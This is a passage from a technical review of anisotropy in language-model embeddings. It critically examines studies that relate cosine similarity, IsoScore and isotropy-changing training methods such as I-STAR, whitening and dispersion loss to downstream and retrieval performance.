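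The mix of families also makes high correlations easy to get. OPT dates from 2022 and is much older than the other two. If the six OPT models were the six weakest, a score that separated them from the other twelve but was otherwise random would have an expected rank correlation with ability of 0.67. Within the families, the correlation of spectral entropy with task results was 0.66 to 0.83, but with six models, even 0.83 is not statistically significant. Ranking the OPT models by size gives their exact order of ability, while ranking them by spectral entropy does not.

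Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann handled this problem better in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). They fine-tuned 21 models from five families on English tasks and tested how well the training transferred to up to nine other languages. For six of the models, they reported the transfer score alongside two measures of geometry.

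| Model | Average cosine | Directions holding 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.67 |

The two highest-scoring models and the lowest-scoring one all have a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the model with the lowest cosine similarity has the second-lowest score. The three highest-scoring models have almost all of their variance in two directions, whereas OPT-6.7B's variance is spread over thousands. OPT's training data were almost entirely English, which is enough to explain its poor transfer regardless of its geometry.

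Holmström and colleagues looked for a measure of how far a model's languages share representations, and used the average cosine only as a warning that other measures might be distorted. They tested each candidate's correlation with transfer by removing the effect of model size, repeating the analysis for each task, and comparing the result with random reshufflings of the scores within each family. The only measure that passed every check was based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages, and its overall rank correlation with transfer was 0.90. So the geometry of representations can predict task performance, at least when the measure captures something the task requires.

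None of the comparisons of average cosine or IsoScore has passed checks like these. The counterexamples are more conclusive than the correlations, because two models with the same average cosine and very different task scores are enough to rule out a general cosine threshold for a good model. But they don't show whether changing a given model's isotropy would change its performance. Testing that requires an experiment.

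## Changing isotropy on purpose during training

If anisotropy hurts a model's performance, making its representations more isotropic while changing nothing else should improve its results. Such an experiment avoids the confounding in comparisons between released models. But the intervention must change the geometry without otherwise damaging the model, and several published attempts fail to do one or the other.

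### Calibrating BERT and BART

Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, tested three published remedies during fine-tuning. One was the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues on the rows of the output matrix. Spectrum control penalises the distance between that matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$ and a preset curve that falls slowly:

$$R = \lambda\sum_k (\sigma_k - c\,k^{\gamma})^2.$$

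A variant uses an exponential curve. The third remedy is a flow model, a separate invertible network that learns to map hidden representations to Gaussian noise, which is isotropic.

They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks including SST-2, CoLA and STS-B. They also tested M-BART on translation and BART on summarising news articles, with three runs per setting. The flow model was so slow that they tried it only with BERT and on reduced translation and summarisation data. The table shows some results for the other two remedies. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with human translations and summaries.

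| Task | Model | Unchanged | Cosine penalty | Spectrum control, polynomial | Spectrum control, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | BERT | 91.4 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | BERT | 81.0 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| CoLA (correlation) | BERT | 53.2 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | M-BART | 26.2 | 26.1 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| German to English (BLEU) | M-BART | 22.8 | 23.0 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
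| Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | BART | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

Only two of the 100 comparisons on GLUE showed a statistically significant gain, about as many as chance would produce. One of these was RoBERTa's score on WNLI, which has just 71 test questions. The published mean and spread are consistent with two runs that got 40 questions right and one that got 42. Always giving the more common answer would also get 40 right.

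The cosine penalty and the flow model hardly changed the partition score of the output matrix, so their failure to improve performance is weak evidence about isotropy. Spectrum control raised the score to almost exactly 1 on most tasks and reduced performance the most. Ding and colleagues infer that isotropy and performance are negatively related and advise against calibration.

The failures look more like the result of disturbed training than harm from isotropy itself. BERT's MNLI average of 64.3 has a standard deviation of 27.8, which fits two normal runs at about 80 and one near 32, roughly what guessing among three labels would score. On CoLA and STS-B, which have relatively few training examples, every model with spectrum control produced the same output for every input. On the much larger SST-2, BERT reached the same partition score, and its performance fell by less than a point.

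The choice of matrix may explain the collapse. On GLUE, the matrix seems to be the small layer that scores the labels, because its partition score was nearly the same for all three models but varied with the number of outputs. The score was about 0.91 for two labels, 0.93 for three and 0.95 for a single similarity score. With two labels, the matrix has only two rows, which cannot cover 768 dimensions evenly. The easiest way to bring its partition score close to 1 is to make both rows very short, and then the label scores barely depend on the text.

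This can't explain the losses in translation, where the matrix covers the whole vocabulary. There, the penalty may have overwritten useful structure from pre-training faster than five passes through the fine-tuning data could replace it.

### Higher scores in a space that stays anisotropic

In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on STS-B without an isotropy penalty, training the cosine between two averaged sentence vectors to match human similarity ratings. They then centred the vectors and removed dominant directions, either for all the vectors together or within each of 27 clusters. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, with the partition score in brackets.

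| Processing | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pre-trained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 (0.00001) | 84.4 (0.004) | 34.0 (0.000003) | 81.1 (0.0003) |
| Centred | 59.7 (0.0001) | 84.9 (0.007) | 37.7 (0.08) | 81.3 (0.006) |
| Centred per cluster | 67.7 (0.31) | 80.1 (0.11) | 60.3 (0.69) | 76.0 (0.05) |
| 12 directions removed | 69.2 (0.59) | 82.1 (0.22) | 66.0 (0.86) | 79.7 (0.18) |
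| 12 directions removed per cluster | 74.0 (0.83) | 64.4 (0.60) | 73.9 (0.95) | 61.0 (0.28) |

Fine-tuning raised the partition score by a factor of more than 100 in both models, but the score remained tiny. Isotropy can't have produced the improvement, because pre-trained BERT with centred clusters is about 75 times as isotropic as fine-tuned BERT by this measure but scores 17 points lower on the task.

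The same operations help the pre-trained models and mostly hurt the fine-tuned ones, so their effect depends on the information in the directions they remove. Before fine-tuning, the strongest directions largely reflect word frequency and sentence structure. Rajaee and Pilehvar argue that after fine-tuning, these directions carry knowledge necessary for the task. Keeping only the 68 strongest of BERT's 768 directions lowered performance by only 1.5 points.

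Their claim that the fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few top directions is less convincing. Removing the top 12 lowered BERT's score by 2.3 points and RoBERTa's by 1.4, so other directions must hold much of the relevant information. Scores fell much more when top directions were removed within each cluster, but that may be because subtracting a different mean from each cluster makes vectors from different clusters hard to compare.

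### An isotropy score for small batches

A penalty based on IsoScore would directly target how evenly variance is spread, but training processes text in small batches, and IsoScore is unreliable with few points. A sample of $n$ points from a perfectly isotropic distribution in $d$ dimensions has a participation ratio of only about $nd/(n+d)$. In 768 dimensions, 700 points give a participation ratio of about 366 and an IsoScore of 0.48 instead of 1, and 100 points give an IsoScore of about 0.11. The penalty would therefore mostly reflect batch size.

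Rudman and Eickhoff correct for this with shrinkage, a standard method in statistics. They estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma_S$ from 250,000 token representations before training, update it after every epoch, and mix it with the covariance $\Sigma_X$ of the current batch:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S.$$

IsoScore* is the IsoScore computed from the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\zeta$. With $\zeta = 0$ it is the ordinary score of the batch, and with $\zeta = 1$ the batch has no influence. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, leaving out shrinkage cost ALBERT 3.9%, BERT 6.2% and DistilBERT 0.8% compared with the best $\zeta$. (ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT.)

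Their method, I-STAR, pools the representations from all layers and adds the score to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star).$$

With a positive $\lambda$, the model can lower its loss by becoming more isotropic. A negative $\lambda$ reverses this and rewards anisotropy.

### Rewarding anisotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned the three models on nine tasks and averaged each result over five random seeds. They tried $\lambda$ values of ±1, ±3 and ±5, and the best value was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task. The table shows the change in points from ordinary fine-tuning at the best $\lambda$.

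| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews, two labels | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| SST-5, film reviews, five labels | +0.79 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
| QNLI, does a text answer a question | +1.13 | +0.02 | −1.15 |
| RTE, does a sentence follow | +1.22 | +0.29 | +1.23 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | +0.88 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| CoLA, grammaticality | +0.66 | +0.38 | −0.13 |
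| STS-B, sentence similarity | −0.16 | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| SQuAD, finding answers in a text | +0.01 | +0.74 | +0.46 |

The average gain is about 0.35 points. Tuning could explain much of it, because I-STAR was tuned over 24 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ for each model and task, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than a single baseline. In 19 of the 27 cases, the best $\lambda$ was −1, the weakest negative value tried. The evidence that lowering isotropy helps is therefore modest.

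The evidence that a positive penalty does worse than a negative one is much stronger, since the same sign would almost never do better 27 times by chance. In plots for most tasks, performance also tends to fall as IsoScore* rises, most clearly for SQuAD, RTE and STS-B, though ALBERT shows no clear trend on MRPC or CoLA.

However, the two signs do not disturb a model equally. These models start with an isotropy close to zero, so a negative penalty has little room to change anything, while a positive one pushes the representations far from the arrangement that pre-training produced. Fine-tuning is short, and a model may not recover from such a push in three to five epochs. A control that moved the representations equally far without changing their isotropy would help separate the two explanations. Rudman and Eickhoff themselves note that fine-tuning may not settle whether isotropy is harmful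 and suggest trying I-STAR in pre-training. (They also relate their result to a conflict between isotropy and the clusters a classifier needs.)

A positive $\lambda$ raised isotropy mostly in the early layers. The last layers stayed highly anisotropic, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with isotropic final representations would perform.

They also applied the cosine penalty to the last layer's hidden representations, which lowered the nine-task average by 1.3 points for ALBERT, 0.4 for BERT and 0.3 for DistilBERT. The penalty moved the mean of the vectors, mainly in one dimension, but left IsoScore* below 0.01 in the models they checked. The variance therefore did not become more even, and the losses came from the shift of the mean or from the disturbance it caused.

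### Sharing the learning signal with rare words

Pre-training gives a model more time to adapt. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) changes the training target instead of adding a penalty on geometry. Syntactic smoothing lowers the correct token's target probability from 1 to $1-\alpha$ and divides the remaining $\alpha$ among other tokens in proportion to their grammatical similarity to it. Two tokens are similar if they occur as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in similar proportions. A rare verb therefore receives some of the learning signal whenever a common verb is the correct token.

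Frequency bias was measured with BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. The bias is the model's accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has the more common words, minus its accuracy on pairs where that sentence has the rarer ones. The model was an 8-layer version of RoBERTa trained on about 10 million words, more than half of them transcribed speech. Plain label smoothing spreads $\alpha$ evenly over all tokens. In the "fading" rows, $\alpha$ falls to zero by the end of training.

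| Training | Frequency bias | Average cosine | BLiMP | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 0.51 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 69.6 | 79.7 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.40 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| Syntactic, α = 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.40 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 84.9 | 69.7 | 79.2 |
| Syntactic, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.34 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 79.4 |
| Syntactic, fading from 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.40 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
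| Syntactic, fading from 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 84.0 | 68.2 | 78.9 |
| Syntactic, fading from 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 67.7 | 79.1 |

The method removed the frequency bias and cut the average cosine by up to 40%. The bias and the average cosine also had a correlation of 0.73 over checkpoints of all the models during the second half of training, which fits the idea that word frequency contributes to anisotropy.

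Downstream scores did not consistently improve with isotropy. SST-2 rose in every syntactic variant, but the three models with the lowest cosines have the three lowest MNLI scores, 1.4 to 2.4 points below ordinary training. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues describe the method as causing no substantial degradation, which fits most of their results but understates the drop on MNLI. They don't report variation across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Smoothing also changes what the model learns about words, so even a clear gain could not have been attributed to isotropy alone.

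The Coupled Adam optimiser of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk is a cleaner pre-training intervention because it does not change the training target. It greatly increased isotropy but barely changed accuracy.

### Dispersion in GPT-2 and Qwen3

The best recent evidence in favour of spreading vectors out comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They noticed that cosines between tokens rise with depth in small models such as GPT-2 and less so in larger ones of the same family. Suspecting that this holds small models back, they added a loss that pushes the representations $z_i$ of a text apart in every layer:

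$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\arccos(\cos(z_i,z_j))}{\pi\tau}\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest pairs dominate. Four released models were trained on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and their scores on ten benchmarks were averaged over three seeds. Decorrelation penalises correlations between coordinates, and active forgetting periodically resets the input embeddings.

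| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | Active forgetting | Decorrelation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.36 | 35.41 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 38.13 | 38.81 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 46.79 | 46.62 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 53.89 | 55.01 | 55.68 |

Dispersion beat the ordinary loss by 0.7 to 1.5 points in all four models. Part of the gain for GPT-2 may come from tuning, because its settings were chosen as the best of seven on the same ten benchmarks. The other six settings still beat the ordinary loss by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

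A penalty can itself do harm, as another loss in the study did. This loss pushed vectors apart by distance instead of angle, which a model can satisfy by making them longer. It lowered the average for Qwen3-1.7B from 54.57 to 46.22. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss's instability to its being hard to balance against a second penalty, on vector length.

They then trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens with and without the dispersion loss. The average score was 34.84 without the loss and 36.01 with it, and six of the ten benchmarks improved while four declined. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7.4 points, and the other nine gained 0.5 on average. Eight of the ten scores are whole or half percentages, which suggests 200 questions per benchmark. Each of those scores would then have a standard error of about 3 points, and the average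 would have a standard error of about 1 point. A difference of 1.17 between two single runs could easily be chance.

The conflict with I-STAR more likely comes from the stage of training than from the choice between angles and variance, since decorrelation acts on the covariance and also helped. Liu and colleagues kept the original objective and a large body of text, while fine-tuning replaces both. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise added a "push-away" term during language-model training and report lower perplexity within one domain and across domains, though perplexity is not a measure of downstream performance.

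A regulariser can also raise isotropy as a side effect. *REZE* (2026) limits how far text-embedding models drift while they adapt to new domains. It reports a higher IsoScore and less harm to performance outside those domains, but the limit on drift could have caused both.

### Nine models and ten African languages

Meyer and Buys tested the cosine penalty and I-STAR on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, larger than those in the studies above. They applied the penalties to the last layer during the continued training on African languages described earlier, with a separate run for each of ten languages.

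Compared with the same training without a penalty, the cosine penalty changed the nine models' average benchmark scores by −0.2 to +0.4 points (mean +0.06), and I-STAR changed them by −0.2 to +0.1 (mean −0.02). The cosine penalty looks a little better in the larger models, where four of the five with at least 4 billion parameters gained 0.1 to 0.4 points. Qwen3 8B, whose average cosine fell the most, gained only 0.1 points.

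The difference between the two penalties is too small to support Meyer and Buys's conclusion that separating individual vectors matters more than using all dimensions evenly. I-STAR also raised IsoScore by at most 0.029, so the models never came close to using their dimensions evenly. A negative $\lambda$ didn't help either when they tried it on three of the languages, although it had helped in fine-tuning BERT.

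Small effects are unsurprising for a penalty on the last layer, because only the unembedding matrix comes after that layer, and it can adapt to the new geometry. Meyer and Buys found that the other layers hardly changed. Intervening earlier in a model can have a larger effect. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) reports significantly lower performance after blocking a sharp drop in isotropy that normally follows one of the middle-to-late layers.

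## Tasks and analyses that compare vectors by cosine

A trained layer that receives hidden representations can compensate for anisotropy, which may be why the penalties in the last section had so little effect. Search engines that rank documents by cosine and similarity tests that compare cosines with human ratings have no such layer. If anisotropy hurts performance anywhere, it should hurt performance on these tasks.

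### How a ranking survives high cosines, and how it breaks

Most of these tasks depend only on the order of the cosines. A search returns the ten documents with the highest cosines, whether those are near 0.3 or near 0.98. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared vector $m$ and an individual part $z$, which has length 1 and is at right angles to $m$. If two individual parts have a cosine of $c$, the full vectors have a cosine of

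$$\frac{\|m\|^2 + c}{\|m\|^2 + 1}.$$

The table shows four pairs of texts with $\|m\|^2 = 24$.

| Pair | Cosine of the individual parts | Cosine of the full vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Same topic | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Least similar | −0.25 | 0.95 |

The shared vector compresses all the cosines into the range from 0.95 to 0.99 but leaves their order unchanged. The new cosines are a linear function of the old ones, so their Pearson correlation with human ratings also stays the same. A fixed threshold fails, however, and low numerical precision can create ties. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has steps of about 0.004 just below 1, so it can represent only about ten values between 0.95 and 0.99, and many pairs would get the same score.

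The order can change if the individual parts differ in length. When $m$ is long, the cosine is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\|z - z'\|^2}{2\|m\|^2},$$

so it ranks pairs by the distance between their individual parts and not by the angle. With $\|m\|^2 = 100$, two vectors with individual parts (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.990. Two with parts (1, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine of only 0.961, even though those parts point in exactly the same direction. Centring reverses the ranking, to 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the length of the individual part carries meaning.

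A dominant dimension does more damage if its value varies for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose a query has the value 7 in such a dimension, and the rest of every vector has length 1. The correct document has the value 3 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query in the remaining dimensions. A wrong document has the value 7 and a cosine of 0 in the remaining dimensions. The full cosines are 0.975 for the correct document and 0.980 for the wrong one, so the wrong one ranks higher. If the dimension averages 5, centring changes the values to 2 for the query, −2 for the correct document and 2 for the wrong one. The cosines become −0.64 for the correct document and 0.80 for the wrong one, which widens the gap. Only shrinking or removing the dimension solves the problem.

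An average cosine of about 0.97 is compatible with both the harmless case in the table and this harmful one.

### Whitening, flows and contrastive training

The raw vectors of BERT-type models do surprisingly badly on sentence similarity, as Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) recount in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*. BERT-flow (2020) tried to improve them with a flow model, the kind of invertible network described in the last section. Its developers trained the network on text from the data sets they wanted to test on, to make BERT's sentence vectors follow an even, Gaussian distribution.

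Whitening pursues the same aim with a short calculation and no training. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) is one of two papers from that year that applied it to sentence vectors. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and decompose it as $\Sigma = D\Lambda D^\top$. The columns of $D$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them.
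3. Multiply every vector by $W = D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top$, which divides its component along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction.

After whitening, the covariance matrix is the identity and the IsoScore is 1. If one direction has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 0.25, whitening shrinks components along the first to a third and doubles those along the second. Other matrices $W$ also produce an identity covariance, but they all satisfy $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. The inner product of two whitened vectors is therefore $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}y$ for any of these matrices, so the choice of matrix doesn't affect the cosines.

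Mu and Viswanath's method deletes the strongest directions and leaves the others unchanged, whereas whitening keeps every direction but magnifies the weakest, which may contain mostly noise. Whitening also needs many more texts than dimensions. If $n$ texts are too few to span the space, whitening typically gives every pair the same cosine, $-1/(n-1)$.

*A Simple and Plug-and-play Method for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Enhancement* (2023) describes whitening as the most promising way to improve sentence vectors without extra training. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that the effect of whitening depends on the model and the task, and advises against it for classification.

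Contrastive training changes the model itself. Each training example is a pair of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. For text $i$ with vector $h_i$ and its partner's vector $h_i^+$, a typical loss is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,h_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(h_i,h_j^+)/\tau)},$$

where $j$ runs over all the pairs in the batch and $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar texts dominate. The loss falls when a text moves towards its own partner and away from everyone else's. Contrastive training therefore tends to spread the vectors out, but it also teaches the model which texts should be close. Better results after such training are not evidence for isotropy alone.

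### Finding translations by cosine

Hämmerl and colleagues tested how far whitening can close the gap between raw and specially trained vectors. They used two pre-trained multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, and multilingual S-BERT, a version of XLM-R further trained on translated sentence pairs. One task, Tatoeba, covers 36 languages and uses cosine to find a sentence's English translation among about 1,000 candidates. The other is scored by the correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings for pairs of sentences in different languages.

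| Model | Processing | Average cosine | Correct translations | Similarity, Arabic–English | Similarity, Turkish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | None | 0.92 | 50.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| XLM-R | Whitening | 0.00 | 70.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| mBERT | None | 0.73 | 37.5% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| mBERT | Whitening | 0.00 | 45.1% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| S-BERT | None | 0.35 | 85.2% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| S-BERT | Whitening | 0.00 | 87.4% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

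Translation retrieval with unprocessed XLM-R vectors is 50.4% accurate, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, even though the vectors' average cosine is 0.92. Dimension 588 alone contributes 0.77 of that average. Setting it to zero raised accuracy only to 53.0%, so most of the average cosine came from a component that had little effect on the ranking. Setting the 18 largest dimensions to zero gave 60.1%, and whitening gave 70.0%.

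The average cosine also fails to rank the models, even though cosine decides every answer. XLM-R has a higher average than mBERT but finds more translations. After whitening, all three models have an average of zero and their accuracies are 70%, 45% and 87%. (Centring alone brings the average to about zero.)

Part of the remaining gap has to do with where the languages lie relative to each other. In plots of XLM-R's sentence vectors, Arabic and Bengali each form a cloud almost separate from the English one. Rajaee and Pilehvar's cluster-based method raised accuracy by more than 20 points for Arabic and Bengali, but by only about five for German, which already did well. S-BERT learned from translations to place equivalent sentences together, so its advantage over whitened XLM-R reflects an alignment between languages that isotropy can't supply.

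### When another metric beats cosine

Parupudi compared 19 similarity formulas on 19 encoders and seven data sets of sentence pairs to find when a different formula would do better than cosine. Each formula's score was the rank correlation between its similarities and the correct labels. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance, and well spread otherwise.

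The best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001 on average for the ten well-spread encoders, and by 0.055 for the nine crowded ones. Replacing the numbers in each vector by their ranks and correlating the ranks gave nearly all of that gain. A coordinate of 500 then counts only as the largest of several hundred and can't dominate the result. The Canberra distance, which gained 0.051, adds up $|x_i-y_i|/(|x_i|+|y_i|)$ over the coordinates, so no coordinate can contribute more than 1.

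The table shows six encoders for which Parupudi gives individual gains.

| Encoder | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Average cosine | Gain over cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.572 | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 10.1% | 0.907 | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 8.4% | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.5% | 0.415 | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.4% | 0.051 | −0.001 |

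In these six, the gain follows the share of variance exactly but doesn't follow the average cosine, which is much lower for Qwen2.5-7B than for RoBERTa. Over all 19 encoders, the share of variance had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore, though GPT-2 is an extreme case that accounts for much of the difference. E5-large has the harmless kind of anisotropy. Its average cosine is high, probably from a shared mean, but its variance is well spread and plain cosine works for it.

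The 1% limit is rather arbitrary, because an even share of the variance depends on the number of dimensions. SFR-Embedding-Mistral counts as well spread even though its largest coordinate holds about 20 times an even share, while BERT counts as crowded even though its largest holds about 12 times. This is a minor problem, because the correlations don't depend on the limit.

Parupudi then removed the strongest principal directions and compared the vectors by cosine again. With ten directions removed, the crowded encoders' average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other formulas' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. The well-spread encoders' score fell by 0.014, so their strongest directions held useful information. This is strong evidence that dominant directions distort cosine rankings, but they don't explain most of the difference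 between the two groups. The well-spread encoders scored 0.602 before any processing, and removing directions closed only a third of the gap between the crowded encoders and that score. Most of the well-spread encoders had contrastive training, and removing directions from other encoders can't reproduce its effects.

### Search engines built on language models

A dense retriever turns a query and every document into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the quality of the top ten results fell when they introduced spelling mistakes into the query, changed its word order, substituted synonyms or paraphrased it. They also tested corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents designed to appear in the results for many queries.

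They correlated these losses with the average cosine between document vectors for seven retrievers on three collections: NQ, MS MARCO and HotpotQA.

| Alteration | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Retrievers with a higher average cosine lost more performance, with a correlation on MS MARCO of 0.92 for changed word order and 0.91 for poisoning. Average cosine had no consistent relationship with the effect of paraphrasing on NQ or MS MARCO. IsoScore had no consistent relationship with the effect of any query change, and on NQ and HotpotQA the more isotropic retrievers were, if anything, easier to poison.

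The study compared only seven retrievers and calculated 36 correlations for the two measures, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the spelling and synonym results, because they agree across collections. But the retrievers also differ in size and training, which could affect both their average cosine and how well they handle unusual words. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss from spelling mistakes on NQ fell from 17.4% at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% at 8 billion.

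Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for search with and without a penalty on the cosine between documents. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the penalty lowered the average cosine from 0.801 to 0.139, but search quality was 35.5 in both cases. The penalty also did not make the model consistently more robust.

This is one of the most informative results on the question, because cosine decides the ranking and nothing else about the training changed. It is also what we would expect from the arithmetic above if the penalty mostly removed a shared vector. Hämmerl and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which whitening and flow models improved search results. The two findings are compatible because whitening also evens out the variance, which a penalty on the average cosine may not do.

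### Neighbours shared by questions and answers

A geometric measure can predict results on these tasks very well if it includes information about the task. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested 25 embedding models on data sets of paired texts, such as questions with their answers. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the question and the ten nearest neighbours of the answer, and measured how closely the two sets correspond. The correspondence is high if questions that lie close together have answers that also lie close together.

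| Data set | Pairs | Rank correlation of overlap with score |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, ten languages | Sentence and translation | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| WebFAQ, 13 languages | Question and answer | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| ARCChallenge | Question and answer | 0.89 |
| SummEval | Document and summary | 0.64 |
| RTE3, four languages | Statement and contradiction | −0.23 to 0.39 |

Nothing comparable exists for average cosine or IsoScore. The overlap depends on which texts are close to one another, so a vector that all texts share should barely affect it.

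However, calculating the overlap requires the correct pairs, and anyone who has 5,000 sentences with their translations can already check how often the nearest English sentence is the right one. The overlap is therefore more useful for explaining a benchmark score than for replacing the benchmark. Some of the correlations may also be high because several of the models handle only English and will do badly on both the overlap and the score in other languages. English had the lowest correlation in WebFAQ, at 0.62, which fits this explanation. ARCChallenge doesn't fit it, since it is also in English and had a correlation of 0.89, or 0.945 when the queries included a task prompt.

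RTE3 shows that the relationship depends on how the task is scored. Myntti and colleagues used only its contradictory pairs. A model scores higher on these by placing the two texts in each pair far apart, and keeping their neighbourhoods similar doesn't help with that.

A second measure gives more direct evidence that the pairing matters. Myntti and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data, and measured how concentrated the difference between a text and its partner was in a few of those directions. For Greek and English sentences, this concentration correlated at 0.90 with the translation score. When they matched each sentence with a random one instead of its translation, the correlation fell to 0.22. The random pairs still had the overall offset between Greek and English, but it did not predict the score.

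### Three vectors for one sentence

Cosine can also be a misleading measure of whether two vectors contain the same information. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special first token, and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between the three, then trained linear classifiers on each representation for 216 linguistic tasks.

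In Electra, the average of the token vectors is almost at right angles to the first token's vector and very close to a random token's. Yet on a test of whether a pronoun agrees in gender with the noun it refers to, the average scored 0.93, closer to the first token's 0.88 than to the random token's 0.68. In RoBERTa, all three vectors are close together, but on the same test the average scored 0.70, the first token 0.34 and the random token 0.56. Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine is too superficial a measure of the dimensions to detect this kind of information, which lies in weighted combinations of them.

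Dominant dimensions probably explain the RoBERTa result. The RoBERTa version in these experiments is XLM-R, and Hämmerl and colleagues found that dimension 588 alone contributes 0.89 to an average cosine of 0.99 in its output layer. If that dimension has a similar value in all three kinds of vector, they will be close by cosine whatever else they contain. In Electra, the averaged vectors could share one mean and the first-token vectors another, with the two means at right angles. Neither pattern would be evidence about grammar. The classifiers can use information in any direction, so these experiments show that cosine is a poor guide to what a vector contains, but they don't measure how well the vectors would work in a search.

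### Measurements of what happens inside a model

Researchers who study the internals of language models often compare vectors by cosine or reduce them to their strongest directions. Anisotropy can distort these analyses even if it doesn't impair the model's use of its representations.

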